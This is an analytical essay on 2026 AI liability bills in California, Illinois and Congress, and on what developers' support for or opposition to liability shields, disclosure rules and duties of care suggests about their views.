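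Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives developers neither immunity nor a presumption of care. It requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving organisations that assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

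McNerney's bill originally replaced the negligence standard for certified developers, but its final version left that standard in place. The final wording is almost the same as SB 1047's four considerations on reasonable care, and it leaves developers' position under negligence law roughly unchanged. A court would normally let a company show that it had followed a recognised standard anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, had pointed out when arguing against the original immunity.

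### The proposed Illinois shield

Illinois legislators considered a much broader protection in 2026. SB 3444 would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) defines those harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a weapon of mass destruction or from certain conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

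Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon. If the weapon kills 99 people and seriously injures nobody else, the victims' families can sue the developer for negligence. If it kills 100, none of the families can, as long as the developer was merely careless and had met the bill's publication requirements. The bill would thus remove negligence liability for the disasters that most worried supporters of SB 1047.

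OpenAI supported SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI told Wired the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required published safety plans and made developers liable for certain serious harms to children.

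OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 3444, which uses the phrase "caused or materially enabled" without defining "materially enabled". Opponents of SB 1047 had called that wording too vague for a law imposing duties. In SB 3444 the vagueness would have helped developers, since a broad reading would have protected them from more claims.

Weil told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused an AI disaster intentionally. Her comment leaves out recklessness, which the bill also did not protect. But proving that a developer consciously ignored a serious danger would still be harder than proving carelessness.

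BillTrack50 (2026) lists the last action on SB 3444 as a committee step on 22 May 2026. A few days later its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, became a co-sponsor of SB 315, which preserves every existing remedy. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that an advocate who opposed the liability shield cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents rejected exempting AI companies from liability. His side commissioned the poll, and the question did not mention the safety documents developers would have to publish, so the figure probably overstates the opposition.

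### Federal proposals

Members of Congress have also tried both to expand and to limit developers' liability. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Injured people, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could all sue. The bill would settle whether software is a product, a question developers have raised in the chatbot cases. The sponsors' decision to address it suggests they did not trust existing law to give every victim a claim.

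Senator Cynthia Lummis had introduced the RISE Act three months earlier. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its model works and where it fails, and it would lose protection if it acted recklessly. The responsibility would fall mainly on the professional, who is expected to check the tool's work. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to catastrophic misuse, where there is no professional to check the model's output before it harms people. Neither bill appears to have become law.

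In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate removed it 99–1 in July. The House text exempted requirements under generally applicable laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Ordinary negligence claims would therefore probably have survived, while a state law like SB 1047 would not have. Like Wiener's opponents in 2024, the House treated AI-specific duties as a burden separate from the law that applies to everyone.

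### Reading the companies' choices

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is some evidence that it takes existing liability seriously, because a company gains little from immunity to claims that cannot succeed. But the company may think such claims would usually fail. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 500 chance that its model will contribute to a $5 billion disaster, and its lawyers think the victims would have a 10 percent chance of winning. Its expected liability is $1 million. If it already publishes the documents required for immunity, qualifying costs it almost nothing, so it would support the bill even though it expected to win most cases.

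That would be consistent with OpenAI's argument in the Florida State University case that it had no duty to warn anyone about the gunman. A liability shield would protect the company if courts rejected such arguments in a case over a larger disaster. OpenAI may also have wanted consistent rules across states. A spokesperson told Munis that the company hoped state laws would inform a national framework. OpenAI gave no public indication that it considered itself liable under existing law.

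SB 813 is even weaker evidence of what developers believed. Its sponsor was Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier under the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the version that offered immunity. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the criteria were unclear and that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to approve certifiers. Trade groups that represent AI companies were therefore willing to give up near-total protection from negligence suits to avoid a regulatory system they disliked.

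The other inference, that companies resisted a duty of care because it mattered to them, also needs some qualification, because many companies did not accept disclosure either. As SB 53 neared its final votes, the Assembly committee still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group as opposed unless the bill was amended. Some may not yet have updated their positions after the latest concessions, but their opposition to a law without a duty of care shows that they objected to more than that duty.

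Cost explains part of the difference between SB 1047 and its successors. By 2025 the leading developers were already publishing safety policies, so a disclosure law required little new work from them. A ban on unreasonably risky releases could have delayed a valuable product, and a penalty based on the cost of training could have been many times larger than $1 million. A company could object to the ban and the penalty and still accept that it owed the public reasonable care.

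Politics also partly explains why the later laws left out the duty of reasonable care. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their June 2025 report. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, so he had good reason to write a bill about transparency whatever he thought of the duty. The omission can support either side. If tort law already imposed the duty, legislators could leave it out without losing much; otherwise, leaving it out spared developers a new obligation.

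A third reason to prefer disclosure was uncertainty about what careful development requires. Anthropic's position changed as it came to see the risks as more concrete. In 2024 the company wanted the state to rely mainly on liability. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, comparing it to the regulation of aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release if a model did not meet high safety standards. That goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have let a developer decide for itself whether to release a model unless the Attorney General persuaded a court to stop it.
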